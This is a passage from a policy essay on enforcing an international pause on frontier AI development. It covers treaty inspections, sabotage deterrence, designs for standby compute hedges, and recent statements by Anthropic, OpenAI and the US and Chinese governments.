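The fourth premise is that closing the gap is better than the alternatives. Scher and colleagues reject it and would have states stop the violator. Their draft starts with diplomacy. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is inadequate, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours.

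The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them all the information that the agreement's technical staff collect. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious, but it wouldn't establish whether the country had violated the agreement.

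If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may also take protective action on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

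A state could not escape the draft agreement's measures by leaving, because they also apply to former members. Scher and colleagues state all this explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one.

Such enforcement would probably work against a small country. The precedents in the draft include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. In all three, the attackers were far stronger than the target. It is hard to believe that China or the United States would accept a strike by the other on its data centres just because it had signed a promise not to retaliate.

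Scher and colleagues prefer to stop violators, but they concede that their measures may fail. World leaders might then have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), propose deterrence by sabotage, which doesn't rely on a treaty. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. Each state would expect this and hold back. For someone worried about losing control of AI, sabotage has an advantage over resumption because it removes a dangerous project instead of adding another.

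Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be stable. Governments may not agree on which project crosses the line or notice when one does, and a state that expects sabotage can hide, spread out or harden its data centres. An attack might only delay the project, and between nuclear powers it could start a war. Sabotage is most useful against a large, visible project, but such a project would also leave time for diplomacy.

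Under shared control, each party could halt the other's computing. Besides mutual switches and licences, Scher and colleagues suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. Such controls would act faster than any hedge and would not require attacking anyone's territory.

The same switch could cause havoc if a country used it without good reason. If a government relied on AI in its hospitals, banks and armed forces, the switch would let a rival shut them down in a crisis. No one has built a switch that both sides could trust. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes throughout that it will not exist, in which case great powers would keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

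None of these alternatives is clearly reliable against a great power, so the fourth premise is stronger than critics of resumption would like. But resumption can also be a poor response. If the main danger is losing control of AI, continued restraint with sanctions and pressure may be better than a race, even if it leaves the violator ahead.

### Designs for a hedge

A state that keeps a hedge could reduce some of these dangers by choosing its form. The judgements in the table are rough because nobody has tried any of these designs with AI.

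| Design | Response time | Time for diplomacy | Openness to misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared and inspected | Hours to days for chips in use | Little | Low for chips, higher for saved models and teams |
| Equal in size | Same as before | Same as before | Moderate, because methods may differ |
| Deliberately slow | Weeks or more | Weeks, if the violator is equally slow | Low, because inspectors can see the changes |
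| Jointly held | Depends on the partners' consent | Long | Low |
| Defence and safety research only | Immediate for permitted work, long for frontier training | Long | High without access to the research |

Declaring standby capacity and opening it to inspection helps other states understand it but does not slow its activation. If a state can switch 100,000 chips to training overnight, an honest report the next morning gives the other side little time to talk. Inspection is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good standby arrangement.

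Two reasons for states to keep equal standby capacity are that it seems fair and that unequal readiness was the most dangerous case in the model of two states rearming. But equal chips do not guarantee equal speed in AI, because one side may have better training methods. Equal computing power can also leave less time to respond to a violation. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such countries could not start at the monitoring cost in the main example, but it could at half that cost.

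The two results are consistent because the leader and the follower don't need to respond to a violation equally fast. A clear leader can respond slowly because its lead gives it time, though equal chips take some of that time away. The leader would still be safer than the follower, so the follower may refuse to sign unless the chips are more equal. A negotiator may have to accept a shorter agreement to get the follower's signature.

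A slow hedge keeps the chips but adds a step that takes weeks before restricted work can resume, such as rebuilding the fast connections between groups of chips. It offers the best balance of the five hedges as long as the same step delays the violator. If the violator trains on hidden chips that don't need this step, only the honest side is delayed. In Gan's main example, a one-sided delay of two months shortens the agreement by eight months. A slow hedge therefore requires a thorough search for undeclared chips, and a short delay is safer than a long one.

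Joint ownership of standby capacity works better against outsiders than against the owners themselves. The United States and China could keep a shared cluster in a third country and use it if another state broke out of the treaty, with little risk that either would mistake the other's plans. But if China were the violator, it could refuse consent to using the cluster. The rules could take away a violator's vote, but the parties would first have to agree that there had been a violation.

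A state could also reserve its standby capacity for defence and safety research. If another country broke the treaty, the state would use its chips to protect computer networks, detect attacks and study how to control advanced AI, but would not train a stronger model. This would avoid adding a second frontier project but leave the violator in the lead. Other countries could also easily mistake the work for frontier development or preparation for an attack, because safety researchers often train and test models, and a system that finds flaws in software can help to repair or attack it.

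Safety research also helps before anyone cheats. If both countries commit to the same programme during the pause, cooperation becomes safer and cheating less tempting. Gan finds that this extends the pause in the main example from month 18.9 to month 25.5. If monitoring is cheap, but not otherwise, this is a longer gain than instant restart offers over a two-month delay. In either case, the shared research does not bring a race any closer. Verifying it would take resources, and inspectors would have to make sure that neither side was improving its models under the label of safety research.

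On balance, the arguments favour a modest hedge. States should declare the chips that already serve customers, add a few weeks to the time needed to convert them to training, and spend any extra money on monitoring and safety research. They have little reason to pay for idle data centres or rehearse a frontier training run, since both would shorten the time for talks and look like preparation to cheat. This advice assumes that inspectors can find most hidden chips. If they cannot, a state that fears a rival's advantage has a better case for standby capacity it can use quickly, while a state that fears losing control of AI has more reason not to rely on chip limits alone.

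### What companies and governments have said

The closest current policy comes to a hedge is restraint that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

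This policy follows the same reasoning as the second premise, that falling behind could be worse than taking the risk. But a state that keeps standby capacity can stop first and resume if a rival cheats, whereas a company with this policy may never stop in a close race. If every leading developer adopted it, each could cite the others as its reason to continue.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for reciprocal restraint in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September 2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need partners, which raises the question of how each participant would respond if another broke its word.

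The American government has shown little interest in limiting AI. In late September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could help in a disputed violation by letting either government ask for an explanation before deciding whether to respond.

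No government is known to have proposed keeping AI capacity on standby in case a treaty is violated. The United States and China have not accepted a limit on training, so neither currently has any restricted training to resume.
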